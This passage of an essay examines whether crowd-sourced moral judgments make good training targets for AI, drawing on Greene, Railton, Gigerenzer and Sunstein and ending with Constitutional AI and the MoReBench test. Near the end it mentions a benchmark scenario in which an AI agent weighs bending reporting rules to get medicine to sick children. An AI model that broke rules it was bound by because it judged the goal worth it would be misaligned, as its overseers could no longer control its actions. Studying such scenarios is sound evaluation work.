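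Dale and Gawronski reject a possible defense of Greene, that reluctance to act is itself rule-based because "first, do no harm" is a moral rule. Putting people in a happy mood lowers their sensitivity to norms but leaves their preference for inaction unchanged, which is hard to explain if emotion drives the reluctance to act but not the sensitivity to norms. Dale and Gawronski conclude that the dual-process theory can account for all the findings only by changing its assumptions from one to the next.

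That verdict seems fair for the simple version of the theory, but it doesn't show that there is only one process. As Dale and Gawronski say, the model describes patterns of answers, not the mental processes behind them. The verdict also doesn't affect the No Cognitive Miracles Principle, but it does limit how much anyone can infer from a label. When a worker marks a harmful but beneficial act as "wrong", she may be applying a norm, judging that the harm outweighs the benefit, or disliking intervention. Nobody can tell which from a dataset with only one version of each case, and an AI trained on it may learn the dislike of intervention as if it were a moral rule.

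### Which problems are unfamiliar?

Dale argues that nobody can tell when the principle applies, which would make it useless to a developer. Greene treats learning to drive as an unfamiliar problem and a fear of guns as something we inherit from our culture, though both cars and guns are recent inventions. A learner driver has usually spent years in the passenger seat, played with toy cars and heard adults talk about traffic. Every problem mixes parts that experience has prepared us for with details that are new, so there is no obvious point at which a problem becomes unfamiliar.

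The same problem can also be familiar to one person and unfamiliar to another. Dale gives the example of a daughter of climate scientists who grew up thinking about the planet's long-term future. Climate change is familiar to her, but less so to her friend, a budding philosopher who has thought a little about future generations and hardly at all about the climate. Asking people to check their own familiarity doesn't help much, since people are bad at observing their own minds.

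The lecture notes *Cognitive Miracles* add that a problem can look new without being unfamiliar in Greene's sense. Our ancestors never saw cartoons, yet people effortlessly track cartoon objects the first time they see them, because the quick processes that track objects use principles that also apply to cartoons. To know whether moral intuition carries over to a new problem in the same way, we would have to know how it works, and we mostly don't.

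Lott reports two rough signs that Greene offers for spotting an unfamiliar problem. A problem is probably unfamiliar if it arises from recent cultural developments, or if people disagree about what to do and the disagreement doesn't seem to come from different beliefs about the facts. Both signs would be easy to check in a set of crowd judgments, and the second only requires counting votes. But people also disagree about familiar problems, as Dale notes, and they can agree about unfamiliar ones. Greene reports that people in many cultures judge pushing the man to be worse than flipping the switch. If 69% of workers call the push wrong, a random panel of five will produce at least four votes for "wrong" about half the time. ETHICS used that threshold for its short scenarios, so without its separate ban on dilemmas, it would often have accepted the verdict that Greene trusts least.

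Dale's argument is strongest against a sharp line between familiar and unfamiliar problems, but a developer may not need one to be more confident in labels about promises than in labels about digital minds. His point that people differ in what is familiar to them is harder to answer. A stored label doesn't record whether the worker who judged an end-of-life case was a nurse or someone who had never thought about the issue, so a majority vote counts them equally.

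### Does it matter where an intuition comes from?

Lott accepts the psychology for the sake of argument but denies that it settles anything in ethics. His example is the *doctrine of double effect*, according to which harm we intend as a means to an end is harder to justify than equal harm we merely foresee. The doctrine fits most people's verdicts on the switch and the footbridge, and Greene suspects that philosophers adopted it for that reason. Lott replies that if we can't justify the doctrine, we should doubt it whatever the psychologists find, and if we can, it doesn't matter that our automatic responses agree with it.

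Some philosophers have tried to justify the intuition that harming someone as a means is especially wrong. Warren Quinn, for example, argued that a person who does this treats the victim as material for his own plans, which is an especially bad way to treat a free and equal human being. Quinn offers a reason for the intuition rather than a summary of people's reactions to trolley problems, and Greene never discusses his argument.

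Lott's reply to Greene defends philosophers who have a justification for their judgments, but it gives crowd judgments much less protection. The reply depends on giving a reason, and a stored label doesn't include one, so how the worker reached her verdict is among the few things that could make us trust it. Lott also allows that experiments can reveal when people respond to features they themselves consider irrelevant, such as personal force. The same kind of experiment could test a dataset of crowd labels.

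### Railton's defence of trained intuition

The philosopher Peter Railton, to whom Greene (2017) was replying, thinks Greene and others have been too critical of intuition. In Railton's view, the brain systems that produce our feelings about actions are good at learning patterns from long experience, including patterns we can't put into words. He imagines a defence lawyer in a murder trial who senses that her usual detached style is failing with the jury. She drops it, speaks from the heart and wins. Her feeling drew on years of courtroom experience and was neither fast nor mindless.

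Railton similarly defends a verdict that psychologists have often used to make people look foolish. Mark and Julie, an adult brother and sister, decide to have sex once, using several kinds of birth control, and in the story no harm comes of it. Most people condemn them and then struggle to say why. Railton replies that the pair were playing Russian roulette with their relationship, so people may be detecting a real risk that they can't explain.

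Greene agrees that feelings come from learning and that the learning can be sophisticated. He responds with a distinction from computer science. A *model-based* learner learns what causes what and uses this to choose actions that lead to its goal. A *model-free* learner attaches values directly to actions that were rewarded before, which takes less computation but adapts poorly. In a classic experiment, researchers train a rat to press a lever for food, then let it eat until it is full and put it back in the cage. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing even though it no longer wants the food, because it has attached the value to pressing itself.

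Greene thinks the footbridge dilemma misleads us in a similar way. In ordinary life, shoving people violently hurts them and gets us into trouble, so we rightly learn to recoil from it. The dilemma then stipulates that a shove will have the best possible result. Our horror comes from a sound lesson, but the dilemma reverses the usual connection between violence and harm. He objects in the same way to the argument that utilitarianism would approve of slavery if slavery made people happier overall. He says that before trusting our revulsion, we should ask whether such a world is realistic. As a test, he asks whether you would spend half your life as a slave in order to own one for the other half. If almost nobody would, then slavery almost certainly takes more happiness from the enslaved than it gives the owners, and the example describes a world very unlike ours.

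The test illustrates the kind of reasoning Greene wants more of, because it replaces a feeling about an act with a question about its effects. Thinking for longer without such a question may achieve nothing. Greene warns of "garbage in, garbage out", because people who begin a long deliberation with bad intuitions may end up following them or compromising between them and good ones.

Greene grants in a footnote that some intuitive judgment may also rest on unconscious models of cause and effect. He expects those models to be inflexible too, since conscious thought can't easily access and correct them, but this is more of a prediction than a finding.

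### When experience teaches the right lesson

Greene and Railton largely agree on what makes an intuition good. Greene says the learner needs two things. The first is good data, meaning experience that represents the cases she will face later. Learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone for the Mediterranean, but not for ice fishing in Manitoba. The second is a good trainer, meaning feedback that rewards what she really values. A rat whose favourite food contains a slow, undetectable poison will eat itself to death despite getting prompt, consistent feedback. Railton writes that moral feelings can only be as informative as the experience behind them.

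Psychologists arrived at much the same conditions for professional skill. Daniel Kahneman, best known for his work on errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied experts at work, agreed in a joint 2009 paper that whether to trust an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Chess masters meet both conditions, since the same positions lead to the same troubles and every game ends in a result. *Cognitive Miracles* quotes a similar rule from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who advises trusting an intuition if past experience is representative and included plenty of valid feedback, and being careful otherwise. The notes recommend this rule as a way to apply Greene's principle without first deciding which problems are unfamiliar.

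Everyday promises satisfy Hogarth's rule fairly well. When the narrator stays in bed, his sister is stranded that same morning and will probably tell him what she thinks. After enough feedback like that, most people have a decent sense of which excuses are acceptable. Someone who buys a cheap phone, by contrast, never hears from the miner who got hurt producing the metal in it, so she gets no feedback that could correct her intuition that the purchase was harmless.

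Unlike feedback in chess, moral feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. The narrator learns from his sister's anger that she disapproves, which is usually, but not always, a sign that he did wrong. In a community that shuns anyone who befriends a despised minority, people get fast, frequent and consistent feedback, and they learn from it that such friendships are wrong. For this reason Greene separates "Me vs. Us" problems, where selfishness threatens cooperation within a group, from "Us vs. Them" problems, where groups with different values or interests clash. He expects intuition to be fairly reliable on the first kind and unreliable on the second, because we learn what our own group rewards.

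He supports this by saying that when moral intuitions conflict, they must be wrong at least half the time. Assuming there is a right answer, that is true of two people who contradict each other, but not of a crowd. If 90% of workers say one thing and 10% say the opposite, as few as 10% of them may be wrong. It may equally be the 90% who are wrong, and we can't tell which from the vote.

Railton has a good counterexample to pessimism about group conflict. Many Americans changed their minds about same-sex marriage within a few years, and he thinks the change came largely from feeling, as people discovered that relatives, friends and colleagues were gay. Greene agrees but suspects that the case is unusual. Gay children are born into hostile families all the time, so the conflict arose within groups, whereas a white couple with strong racial prejudices won't unexpectedly have a Black child.

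### Which labels each side would trust

Neither Greene nor Railton wrote about labels for AI. Applying their criteria to five kinds of case gives roughly the following.

| Kind of case | Feedback people usually get | Greene | Railton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating within a group | Frequent, though undetected cheating teaches little | Mostly trust | Trust |
| Broken promises | Frequent and quick | Trust | Trust |
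| Harm to distant strangers | Very little, since the victims are out of sight | Distrust | Trust only from people with relevant experience |
| Very large numbers of victims | Almost none | Distrust | Probably distrust |
| New technology | None at first, more as people use it | Distrust, at least early on | Trust more as experience grows |

Greene and Railton would agree about most of the Norm Bank's everyday material, such as blenders and ignored phone calls. They would probably also agree about very large numbers, because no one has caused a thousand deaths and then a million and learned how much worse the second was. They would disagree about distant harm and new technology. Railton's view suggests looking for workers who have lived with the problem, such as people who have cared for a parent with the help of a companion robot. Greene's view suggests asking workers to estimate effects,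 or not using their verdicts as targets at all. Dale's criticism of Greene supports Railton's option, since it implies that familiarity depends on the person as much as on the problem, and a developer could record it by asking workers.

Of the three collections described earlier, the ETHICS scenarios best meet these standards because they stay close to ordinary life. The Moral Machine meets them least well because its cases involve a new technology and its visitors had no experience of choosing whom a car should kill. Greene might endorse the crowd's preference for saving more lives, but he would do so because an argument supports it, and the number of visitors who chose it would add little.

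Greene proposes a "double-wide" version of Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which we also consider how reliable the mental processes behind each verdict are. In a training set, that could mean giving labels on cases about promises more weight than labels on cases about trolleys. Somebody would have to set these weights, and Greene's critics would set them differently.

Good labels don't remove the problem, because the model also learns from familiar cases. A model trained on a million sound verdicts about rudeness and broken promises will still produce a verdict on whether a company may delete a digital mind, even though its training hasn't prepared it for that question.

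### What quick, paid labelling adds

A worker paid per case has a reason to answer quickly. The arguments above suggest that this does little harm in cases about promises, since her first reaction draws on a lifetime of experience. But when the problem is unfamiliar, answering quickly leaves no time for the reasoning that Greene's principle requires.

The closest evidence on hurried answers is indirect and comes from the cognitive-load experiments. If rushed workers respond like distracted participants, Gawronski's results suggest that their labels would favour inaction but show no less concern for consequences. But distraction is not the same as haste, and Dale and Gawronski cite other studies that conflict with the finding that load makes people less willing to accept harm for the greater good. The participants also judged deaths and other serious harms, so the results may not apply to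 judgments about rude remarks.

The job also gives workers little chance to improve their moral judgment. A worker who judges 500 cases about medical AI never finds out what happened to any patient, so she knows no more about outcomes when she judges the last case than when she judged the first. If her pay or her next assignment depends on agreeing with other workers, she does get feedback, but she learns from it to predict the majority. In Greene's terms, that is bad training for judging what is right.

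Slower and better-paid work would help only if contractors used the extra time to get new information, such as facts about the patients or an estimate of how many people a policy affects. Answer ratings may have a small advantage, because the replies a contractor compares can contain facts and arguments she didn't have. But the replies can also contain bad arguments that sound good, and we can't tell from the trolley experiments which effect is larger.

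## The case that simple moral rules work where they fit the environment

Greene judges a moral intuition by the experience that trained it, while Gerd Gigerenzer focuses more on the environment where people use it. A crude rule like "do what your friends do" can serve the same person well in one environment and badly in another. On Gigerenzer's view, whether people's moral intuitions are reliable therefore depends on the environment. This is a problem for developers, because a stored label records the verdict but leaves out most of the environment.

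### Small worlds and large worlds

*Moral Satisficing* (Gigerenzer, 2010) starts from a distinction by the statistician Leonard Savage. In a *small world*, you know every option, every consequence and every probability, so you can calculate the best choice. The standard method is to multiply the value *xᵢ* of each consequence by its probability *pᵢ* and add up the results, which gives an expected value of Σ*pᵢxᵢ*. A lottery is a small world, and so is the footbridge dilemma, in which the experimenter guarantees that the man's body will stop the trolley. In a *large world*, you lack some of this information, and something you didn't foresee may happen.

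Most moral decisions are made in large worlds. The airport narrator doesn't know whether his sister can find a taxi, whether she will miss her flight or how long she will hold it against him. The mathematician Blaise Pascal faced the same problem when he used expected value to argue for believing in God. He couldn't supply the probabilities, and atheists later reached the opposite conclusion by using their own numbers.

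When we can't do the full calculation, getting as close to it as we can isn't necessarily better than following a simple rule. Gigerenzer argues this from the theory of the second best, a result from economics. An optimum usually depends on several conditions, and if you can't meet one of them, meeting more of the others won't necessarily bring you closer to the best outcome and may even make things worse. But this doesn't show that the simple rule is better.

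Gigerenzer thinks that people in large worlds mostly rely on heuristics, and he offers four as a start. *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?* (Gigerenzer and Sturm, 2011) lists the conditions under which each is *ecologically rational*, meaning that it suits the environment.

| Heuristic | What it tells you to do | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Default | If there is a default, do nothing about it | Whoever set the default shares your values, and the consequences are hard to foresee |
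| Imitate your peers | Do what most of your peers do | Things change slowly, and finding out for yourself is costly |
| Equality | Divide a resource equally | The future is unpredictable, past data are few and there are many alternatives |
| Tit-for-tat | Be kind first, then copy your partner's last move | Your partner follows the same rule, and neither of you can leave |

Whether one of these rules is good or bad depends on where it is used. Two spouses who both play tit-for-tat may be kind to each other for decades, but if one of them is always nasty, the rule soon makes the other nasty too. Parents who want to give their children equal attention over the years will succeed by splitting it equally each day if they have two children. With three or more, the same rule gives the middle children less in total, because the eldest and the youngest each get some years with fewer siblings around.

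### How ignoring information can raise accuracy

Textbooks usually say that people who use heuristics give up some accuracy to save effort. Gigerenzer and Sturm argue that a heuristic can sometimes save effort and be more accurate too. They explain this using bias and variance. A method has *bias* if its answers are too high or too low on average, and *variance* if its answers change depending on the data it happens to get. When researchers score predictions by squared error, the expected error is the sum of the squared bias, the variance, and noise that no method can remove.

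Suppose an aid worker has to divide food between two villages, and the northern one needs 55% of it. If he splits the food equally without assessing need, he always gives that village 50%. His bias is 5 points and his variance is zero, so his expected squared error is 25. His colleague surveys a few randomly chosen households to estimate the need. Her estimates are unbiased, but because the sample is so small, they have a standard deviation of 10 points. Her expected squared error is therefore 100, four times his.

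If she surveys four times as many households, her variance falls to 25 and the two methods do equally well. With sixteen times as many, it falls to about 6 and her method does much better. Her original small survey would also beat the equal split if the northern village needed 80% of the food, since the equal split would then have a squared error of 900. Which method is better depends on how unequal the villages' needs are and how much data she can get.

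The best-known real case comes from finance. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a formula that calculates the optimal way to spread money across investments, but he divided his own retirement savings equally. Gigerenzer and Sturm describe a study that compared equal division with his formula and 13 other optimising methods on seven investment problems. The optimising methods had ten years of market data to learn from. Equal division came first on one financial measure, second on another and fifth on a third, and none of the other methods consistently earned better returns. With 50 funds, Markowitz's formula would need about 500 years of data to outperform equal division.

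This is strong evidence that a simple rule can beat a sophisticated one, but it only partly applies to moral training data. The investment data recorded what the funds earned, whereas a moral label records what a worker thought of an action, not how the action turned out. With a million more labels on broken promises, a developer could estimate workers' opinions of them very precisely, but she would learn nothing new about which promises people were better off breaking.

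### Organ donors who never decided

Gigerenzer's main moral example is organ donation. An estimated 5,000 Americans and 1,000 Germans were dying each year waiting for an organ. Most citizens said they approved of donation, but only about 28% of Americans and 12% of Germans had signed a donor card. In France and Austria, 99.9% of people were potential donors.

Gigerenzer suggests that countries with very different organ donor rates differ mainly in their defaults, and that most people in all of them follow the same rule, which is to leave the default alone. Germans are donors only if they opt in, while the French are donors unless they opt out. Selfishness is an unlikely explanation, since Germans would have to be much more selfish than Austrians. Ignorance doesn't explain the gap either. The Netherlands, with a population of 16 million, sent out 12 million letters about donation with practically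 no effect, even though only 16% of the Dutch said in a survey that they were unwilling to donate.

An online experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein supports this explanation. They asked Americans to imagine they had just moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their organ donor status. More than 80% ended up as donors when that was the default, and about half as many did when the default was not to donate. Changing the answer took no effort, so laziness can't fully explain the difference. When there was no default, a large majority chose to donate.

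People follow the same rule in choices that nobody sees as moral. New Jersey and Pennsylvania both offered drivers a choice between a cheap insurance policy with a limited right to sue and an expensive one with an unlimited right. In Pennsylvania, where the expensive policy was the default, 79% of drivers bought it. In New Jersey, where the cheap policy was the default, 30% bought the expensive one. Gigerenzer therefore avoids the phrase "moral heuristics". He argues that cultures change which matters they treat as moral and which as personal taste, but people follow the same rules for both.

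The donor figures do exaggerate what a default achieves. The 99.9% includes everyone who never objected, and not every potential donor ends up donating. After researchers adjusted for other influences, such as fatal road accidents, actual donation rates were 25–30% higher on average in opt-out countries. That difference still amounts to many lives, but it is far smaller than the jump from 12% to 99.9%.

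How well the default rule serves people also varies by country. In Sweden, 81% said they were willing to donate and about 86% were potential donors. In Denmark, 69% were willing and about 4% were potential donors. Danes and Swedes may well have been following the same rule, but because their laws differed, it matched what most people wanted only in Sweden.

### When a good rule misfires

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein agrees that simple rules guide much of everyday morality and usually work. But in *Moral Heuristics and Risk*, Sunstein (2010) worries that people forget why a generalisation works, treat it as a "freestanding or universal" principle, and apply it where its reason no longer holds. He has collected many examples, some of which require us to accept more moral theory than others before we can call them errors.

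The simplest example concerns betrayal. The psychologists Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two equally priced cars. In a serious accident, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying from the crash. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance of being killed by the airbag. More than two-thirds chose the first car, accepting almost double the risk of death. They had no trouble with the arithmetic, since people choosing between plain risks of 2% and 1.01% took the lower one.

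It makes sense to be especially hard on a babysitter who steals from the family, because she has damaged their trust as well as their finances. An airbag can't be disloyal, and buying the other car to punish it mostly hurts the driver. One could object that participants were choosing for themselves, so their horror of being killed by their own airbag is a taste rather than a moral judgment. It would be stronger evidence if people made the same choice for a friend.

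*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting, or to prefer inaction for that reason. Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov found it in decisions about vaccines. Many people worried so much more about the risk from a vaccine than about the risk from the disease that they would expose their own children to the greater danger. In a hypothetical case, a disease kills 10 children in 10,000, and a vaccine prevents it completely but kills five. A parent who refuses the vaccine because she couldn't bear to have caused her child's death doubles the child's chance of dying.

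The rule behind this choice is usually sound, because harmful acts tend to involve worse motives and more certain harm than omissions do. A murderer wants his victim dead and makes sure of it, while a bystander who fails to save a drowning man may not want him to die. Neither difference is present in the vaccine case, where the parent loves the child either way and the probabilities are known.

The vaccine evidence does not clearly show an omission bias, though. Vaccinating is an action, but it also changes the status quo, is an artificial intervention, and causes any harm more directly, and people may dislike any of these features. Psychologists have also found situations in which people prefer action to inaction. And even a pure omission bias would be a principle rather than an error for anyone who believes on reflection that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

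Punishment is the most disputed example. Baron and Ritov asked people, including a group of judges, to set penalties for companies whose vaccines or birth-control pills had harmed someone. In one version, a higher penalty would make the company try harder to produce safe products. In the other, it would make the company more likely to stop production, which would leave less safe products on the market. Most people set the same penalty in both. In a related study, people preferred making companies clean up their own waste, even if it threatened nobody, over spending the same money to clean up far more dangerous waste left by a defunct company.

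People seem to have set penalties by how outraged they felt. That works well enough in most cases, because outrage roughly follows the seriousness of the wrong. But these answers are mistaken only if the effects of a penalty matter. Someone who thinks wrongdoers should simply get what they deserve can look at both versions, notice the difference and give the same penalty again.

### The exchange of 2008

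Gigerenzer and Sunstein debated these questions in a 2008 collection on moral psychology. In *Moral intuition = fast and frugal heuristics?*, Gigerenzer (2008) wrote that heuristics explain how people behave and "are not normative ideals", but that their existence raises normative questions. Sunstein (2008) replied in *Fast, Frugal, and (Sometimes) Wrong* that heuristics operate in the moral domain and lead to moral errors.

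Sunstein also warned that treating moral problems as arithmetic is contentious, and advised writers on moral heuristics to avoid controversial claims about what morality requires. This is good advice, but it creates a difficulty for both men. We can say that equal division beat Markowitz's formula because investors agree that more money is better, whereas most moral rules have no similar score. Critics of heuristics have the same problem. They can show that people who refuse to push the man off the footbridge save fewer lives, but this proves an error only if the number of lives saved settles the question.

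Gigerenzer and Sunstein disagree less about the facts than the title of the reply suggests. Both think that simple rules usually work, and that a rule that works in one environment can fail in another. They differ more on how to respond. Gigerenzer would rather change the environment, for instance by switching a country to opt-out organ donation, than try to change people's minds. Sunstein wants people, especially lawmakers, to notice when a rule no longer serves its purpose and stop following it. One objection to Sunstein's approach is that people who allow themselves exceptions tend to find them when it suits them, so someone who never lies may do better over a lifetime than someone who lies whenever it seems best.

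Sunstein and Gigerenzer also mean different things by a heuristic. For Sunstein it can be a moral rule with definite content, such as "do not betray trust", while Gigerenzer's rules are only ways of coordinating with others, and can lead to charity or to persecution. *On dual processing and heuristic approaches to moral cognition* (2008) likewise argues that psychologists should distinguish the two theories. The difference matters when choosing training data. A million verdicts could plausibly teach a model "do not betray trust", but they are much less likely to teach it "do what your peers do", because the labels rarely record what anybody's peers did.

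### What a survey item leaves out

Gigerenzer advises psychologists to study people in groups and natural settings, not only alone and in hypothetical cases, and to observe behaviour as well as collect statements. In a typical labelling task, a worker sits alone, reads about an invented situation and clicks on a verdict.

In the airport promise example, a brother who plays tit-for-tat might stay in bed because his sister let him down last week, but the sentence includes nothing about last week. A worker who would normally judge him by that rule has to imagine a history for the pair or use some other rule, and different workers will imagine different histories. Some of their disagreement would probably disappear if they all knew the same history, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to differences in values.

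The labelling form is also part of the environment in which workers judge. Johnson and Goldstein's experiment showed that a default can change people's answers even in an imaginary situation where overriding it takes almost no effort. A form with "not wrong" already ticked could plausibly do the same to moral labels, and displaying earlier votes makes it easy for workers to copy them. Developers can easily test for these effects by giving half the workers a form with no default and no visible votes.

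However, removing the setting can be an advantage. The survey, in which 69% were willing to donate, is a better guide to what Danes value than the 4% who were potential donors, because the ordinary environment hid people's preferences. Removing the setting does more harm when the setting contains reasons that bear on the verdict, such as how the sister behaved last week, than when it only nudges people towards one answer.

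A model may then apply the verdict in a setting where the rule doesn't fit. Suppose workers approve of a patient who accepts her hospital's standard treatment without studying the alternatives. That is sensible if the hospital wants what she wants and she can't foresee the consequences herself. But the label "fine" doesn't record that the approval depended on the hospital's good intentions. A model trained on such labels might therefore advise a user to accept the standard settings of a gambling app, whose owner has quite different goals from the user's.

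Gigerenzer and Sturm distinguish three situations that help show how far a test score can be trusted. The easiest is predicting new cases from the same population. Predicting cases from another population is harder, as when doctors validate a tool for diagnosing heart attacks on patients in Boston and then use it in Michigan. The hardest is when something happens that nobody had listed as a possibility. Researchers who hold back part of a moral dataset for testing measure performance only in the easiest situation, but a chatbot's users will present it with all three.

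Gigerenzer and Sturm add that coarse, rigid behaviour can survive a changing environment better than behaviour finely tuned to the past. This gives a little hope for a model that has learned something as broad as "keep your promises". But a network with billions of adjustable numbers is hardly a simple rule in their sense, and we can't tell from its accuracy on familiar cases whether it behaves like a simple rule on unfamiliar ones.

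### Should developers remove every bias?

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question whether it is desirable to avoid these problems by training the heuristics out of a model. They note that newer language models show fewer of the biases psychologists have found in people, and that researchers have mostly assumed this is progress without discussing it.

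They argue first that an apparent bias may be useful. Most people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are identical. This preference breaks the rules of logic, but a doctor may choose the hopeful wording because she knows the alternatives are poor, and the patient may reasonably infer as much from her choice.

Dentella and colleagues also argue that removing a bias is never neutral. For example, a self-driving car that is about to hit three pedestrians might be able to swerve and hit one instead. If the car is biased towards inaction, it will keep going. An engineer who corrects this bias makes the car swerve, and so takes a side on a moral question. They see two ways forward: remove all such biases and accept logical consistency as the standard, or keep the ones that work well in practice. The second option requires deciding what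 counts as working well, and people of different ages, cultures and circumstances will decide differently.

This is an argument rather than an experiment, and it establishes only what the title claims. It gives no reason to think that a more biased model would decide better. Dentella and colleagues extend it to biases that researchers have found only in language models, but it is weaker there. One of these is yes–no bias, a tendency to give the same answer whatever the question proposes. People's habit of leaving defaults alone may have lasted because it helps groups coordinate. It is hard to think of an environment that rewards answering "no" to both "Should I keep my promise?" and "Should I break my promise?", and developers could remove that bias without taking a view on whether promises should be kept.

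### What would count as success?

We can't say that a moral rule works without saying what it is supposed to achieve. The legal scholar Barbara Fried raised this problem in a comment on Sunstein's work. A heuristic is a shortcut to some end, and in factual questions the end is obvious, because a person who guesses the size of a city wants the right number. In ethics, "do not betray trust" could be a shortcut to less harm, or it could matter in itself. If it matters in itself, some of the people who chose the more dangerous car knowingly accepted more risk for something they value, and their choice was not an error caused by the rule.

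Organ donation has the same difficulty. An opt-out law could be judged by whether it saves lives or by whether it matches what people want. A Frenchman who dislikes the idea of donating but never fills in the form to object counts as a success by the first measure and a failure by the second. Gigerenzer doesn't choose between such goals. He presents his theory as a way to help people reach a goal they already have.

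He follows Charles Darwin in suggesting that morality originally served to hold groups together, which imitation and defaults do well. But he also points out that the Mafia and terrorist groups act on moral principles of their own. A newcomer to a community that shuns a minority will gain acceptance by copying the neighbours, avoid having to think, and help keep the majority united. The newcomer's rule fits the environment, but shunning the minority is still wrong.

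A more modest measure is whether people endorse the result when they learn of it. By that standard, the default rule failed most Danes, who said they were willing to donate but whom the law left off the donor list. Testing a verdict on the airport promise this way would mean asking the brother and sister a month later how things had turned out between them. The Moral Machine, Social Chemistry and ETHICS collected verdicts without this kind of follow-up.

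## The case for principles, reasons or experts instead of crowd verdicts

Four of the five workers who judged the airport promise clicked "wrong", possibly for four different reasons. One may think breaking a promise is wrong in itself, another may picture the sister missing her flight, a third may dislike laziness, and the fourth may be guessing what the others will click. The labels record what people concluded but not why, so a model can match them for a bad reason. Critics who raise this problem prefer to train models on written principles, graded reasoning or expert verdicts. These alternatives still depend on human judgment, but from fewer people and at a different point in the process.

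### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that rejects a message about shooting immigrants but accepts one that proposes donating a boat "for them to go home". Both messages express the same hostility, so a model that had learned what was wrong with the first should also object to the second. A model that has only learned to reject messages with violent words will still score well if most of the hostile messages in the test contain such words.

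Researchers rarely check for this. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models, and tallied what they tested.

| What the researchers tested | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| The model's verdicts on cases | 68 |
| Whether verdicts match a reference answer, from a crowd or from experts | 52 |
| Whether verdicts are consistent across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
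| The quality of the model's reasoning | 27 |
| Whether the model can tell that it needs more information | 3 |
| Whether the reasons a model gives are what its verdict really rests on | 0 |

Nearly all the papers also used short cases whose morally relevant features somebody had already picked out. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the last 1%. Outside a test, a user might mention the airport promise halfway through a long message about a new job, without realising that it raises a moral problem.

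Talat and colleagues objected that crowds don't represent the people affected, but Snoswell and colleagues would object even to a perfectly representative crowd. They think reasonable people can disagree about most complex moral problems, so there is usually no single verdict for a model to match. They would judge a model roughly as we judge one another. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should be able to justify them and treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. That seems a better standard than agreement with a majority. But somebody still has to decide where the acceptable range ends, and it is hard to see how they could do that without consulting anyone's verdicts.

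They add, citing work by Christian List and Philip Pettit, that a crowd's majority views can be inconsistent even when each person's views are consistent. Suppose three workers all think that the brother did wrong if, and only if, his promise was binding and he had no good excuse. Anna thinks both are true, so she answers "wrong". Ben thinks the promise was binding but that exhaustion excused him. Carla thinks tiredness is no excuse but that he had only made a casual offer. Two say that the promise was binding and two say that he had no excuse, yet two say that he did nothing wrong. A developer who trains a model on the majority's verdict teaches it the opposite of what the majority's views on the promise and the excuse imply.

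### Correcting the crowd without an answer key

No developer wants a model to copy every verdict people give, so developers correct the data. Hendrycks and colleagues discarded cases on which workers disagreed, and the Delphi team paid for extra labels where the model had shown prejudice. Such corrections mix a description of what people believe with a view about what they should believe. Like the original verdicts, the corrections can't be checked against a set of known right answers.

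A developer who doubts a radiologist's label on a scan can often check it against a biopsy, but there is no comparable test for a crowd worker's label on mercy killing. Philosophers disagree about which moral theory is right, and the developer's own intuitions are moral judgments of the kind she is trying to check. She will also correct only the errors she notices. Developers look for prejudice about race and gender because people already argue about it. If the developer shares an unexamined assumption with the crowd, such as that animals barely matter, she will probably miss it.

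A developer doesn't need a complete moral theory to reject "genocide is okay if it creates jobs" or to notice that a verdict changed with the sister's name. The lack of an answer key matters most on contested questions, where any correction takes a side. Every alternative to crowd verdicts has the same problem, because a principle or an expert can be mistaken too.

### Written principles

The best-known method of training on principles is *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wrote 16 short principles about harmlessness, such as choosing the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote them. The team then trained it to produce the rewritten answers. Next, a model chose which of two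 replies better fitted a principle. The team used these choices instead of human ratings of harmlessness to train the reward model, but kept human ratings of helpfulness.

Crowd workers then compared the finished models and judged those trained with the principles less harmful than those trained on human ratings of harmlessness. So the principles replaced the crowd as the source of the harmlessness target, but the team still used crowd judgments to evaluate the method. The team also admitted that it had picked the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

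Developers' public documents have become longer since then. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude has a few absolute prohibitions but relies mostly on explained values and on the model's judgment in applying them. Anthropic says that Claude models use the document to generate training examples and to rank possible replies. OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how its models should behave and illustrates many of its rules with sample conversations. These documents describe the companies' aims, and showing how far the models comply would take separate tests.

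Written principles have an advantage over crowd labels because outsiders can read them and object. If a company writes that its model must never lie, a critic can say what is wrong with that rule, but nobody can argue in the same way with a pattern spread over thousands of labels.

But people still choose the principles, usually a few employees of one company. A developer can ask a wider group, as Anthropic did in a 2023 experiment. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. That makes the choice more democratic, but it also brings back crowd judgment, now about rules instead of individual cases, and voters may not foresee what a rule will imply.

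A model trained on principles must still apply them to particular cases. Given "Be honest but kind", it has to work out how to respond to a user who wants to invent a flat tyre as an excuse to their sister. That means judging whether the lie is serious, whether the sister would mind, and whether honesty or kindness matters more here. The model learned to make such judgments largely from human writing, and possibly from human ratings. Training on principles therefore leaves many judgments about individual cases to the model, and these are harder to inspect than a table of labels.

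### Grading the reasoning

If verdicts are flawed because they leave out the reasons, a developer could make the reasons part of the target. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with 1,000 scenarios, shows what this involves. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that she cares, and the user wonders whether to force himself to eat it. In others, an AI agent must make a decision, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

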